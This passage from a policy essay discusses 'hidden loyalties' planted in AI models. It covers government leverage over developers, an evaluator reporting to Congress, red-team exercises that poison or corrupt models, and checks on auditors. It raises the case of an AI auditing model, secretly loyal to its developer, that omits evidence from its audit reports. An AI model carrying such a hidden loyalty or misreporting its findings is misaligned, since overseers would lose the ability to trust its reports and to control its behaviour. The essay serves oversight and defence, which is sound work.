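The dispute strongly supports FAI's point about leverage. Agencies began cutting off Anthropic within hours, and the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The Energy and Commerce Departments, which both house potential auditors, took part. Energy's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders, and parts of Commerce removed Claude from their systems. An official who wanted a hidden loyalty in a model could privately threaten its developer with the same cutoffs.

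The Pentagon's demand isn't evidence that anyone has asked for a hidden loyalty, because it was about contract terms and both sides argued over it publicly. FAI isn't a neutral observer, since it filed a brief supporting Anthropic (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

An executive branch evaluator might overlook a model's loyalty to the branch's own leaders. It might also falsely report a loyalty to punish a vendor those leaders dislike, a danger that FAI's argument mostly leaves out. An independent evaluator would give an accused vendor somewhere to take its case.

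### Would an evaluator in Congress work?

The most practical objection is that the expertise is at AI companies, which pay skilled auditors far more than federal pay scales allow. Forty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year. That is only about 2.5% of GAO's budget, but Congress would probably have to pass special pay rules or let GAO hire contractors.

Access to classified systems is harder to arrange. FAI points out that congressional offices mostly use the same products as the public, so outsiders can already test them. But Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for national security customers, differs from the commercial version. An evaluator without clearances couldn't test such a model or see the requests that might trigger a hidden loyalty. GAO has cleared staff, but intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits. Congress would need to give the evaluator a legal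 right to the weights, the post-training data and a copy of the deployed system.

Congress isn't neutral either. The majority party may want to protect a president of its own party, and a model could be secretly loyal to a congressional leader. The head of the evaluator should therefore have a long fixed term, and the minority party should be able to request an audit and see the full result. The evaluator couldn't order an agency to stop using a model, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give executive powers to an official it can remove. Congress would have to act on the findings itself, for example by cutting off funding.

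These objections justify keeping the executive's testers, but not relying on them alone. Congress could require vendors to give the same access to CAISI, an Energy Department laboratory and an evaluator that reports to Congress, perhaps in one secure facility to limit the number of copies of the weights that could be stolen. The evaluators would share equipment but choose their own tests and write separate reports. If only the executive's team passed a model, Congress would have reason to ask why.

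FAI hopes that vendors would welcome such audits, because a company pressured to plant a hidden loyalty could truthfully say that auditors would detect it. Today's detection rates are too low for that to be true, but the company could still say that auditors outside the president's control might detect it, which could be enough to deter a cautious official.

### Practice attacks and voluntary standards

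Better evaluators would still need to know which attacks work against a real company. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies run regular red-team exercises. They base the proposal on Eligible Receiver 97, in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The exercise exposed weak defences and helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command.

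In the exercises, intelligence staff would try to break into a company's data stores, computers and development systems. Private security firms would be given some access and try to corrupt a model, using a separate copy of the training system to avoid ruining a real product. At first, the firms would have full access and know the company's defences. Later rounds would take away these advantages until the defenders could reliably stop the attacks.

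Banerjee and Aarne would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in the second year. The government would classify the results but share anonymised lessons. They aren't sure how to practise poisoning pretraining data. Later training might remove the poison, and a company that couldn't remove it might have to start training again.

These exercises would be useful against outsiders and dishonest employees, but would do little about a vendor's leaders, who could decline to take part. They could also teach a government how to corrupt its own suppliers' models. Banerjee and Aarne divide the work because few people are expert in both kinds of attack. Another benefit of the division is that the intelligence staff wouldn't need to practise planting loyalties.

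They also want NIST to write voluntary standards for protecting AI throughout its development. There has been some progress on related work. CAISI's mandate includes security guidelines and help with voluntary standards, and GSA announced in March 2026 that it and NIST would produce guidelines and checklists for agencies evaluating AI tools. But checklists for choosing a product don't explain how to secure a training run. A voluntary standard would also have little effect on a reluctant vendor until an agency wrote it into a contract. It is unclear whether any agency has started the red-team exercises.

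### Checking the auditors

Auditors increasingly use AI models, which could have hidden loyalties of their own. The agent in AuditBench and the data monitor in Lamerton and Roger's study both ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. If a model like that were secretly loyal to its developer, it could omit evidence of hidden loyalties from its report on the developer's next model. Auditors should repeat important searches with tools from unrelated vendors, preferably including a fully open model. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts.

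Blind tests with planted loyalties can check an evaluator for bias as well as skill. Suppose a separate team gives the evaluator 20 models loyal to foreign states and 20 loyal to serving American officials, all equally well hidden. If the evaluator finds 18 of the first group and 8 of the second, chance would produce a gap that large in that direction only about one time in a thousand. Someone would need to investigate the evaluator's staff or tools. The team that prepares the models shouldn't work for the evaluator, because it could make one group easier to find.

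Auditors with access to weights could also tamper with or steal them. They should work on a copy inside a protected facility, and the vendor and agency should confirm afterwards that the deployed model's hash hasn't changed. A log of every file and tool the auditors used would help investigators if something went wrong.

A hash won't show whether an official persuaded the vendor to change the *next* version, so evaluators should put every request for a change in writing and send a copy to the congressional evaluator. Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would also help, such as barring auditors from owning shares in the companies they test or moving straight into jobs there.
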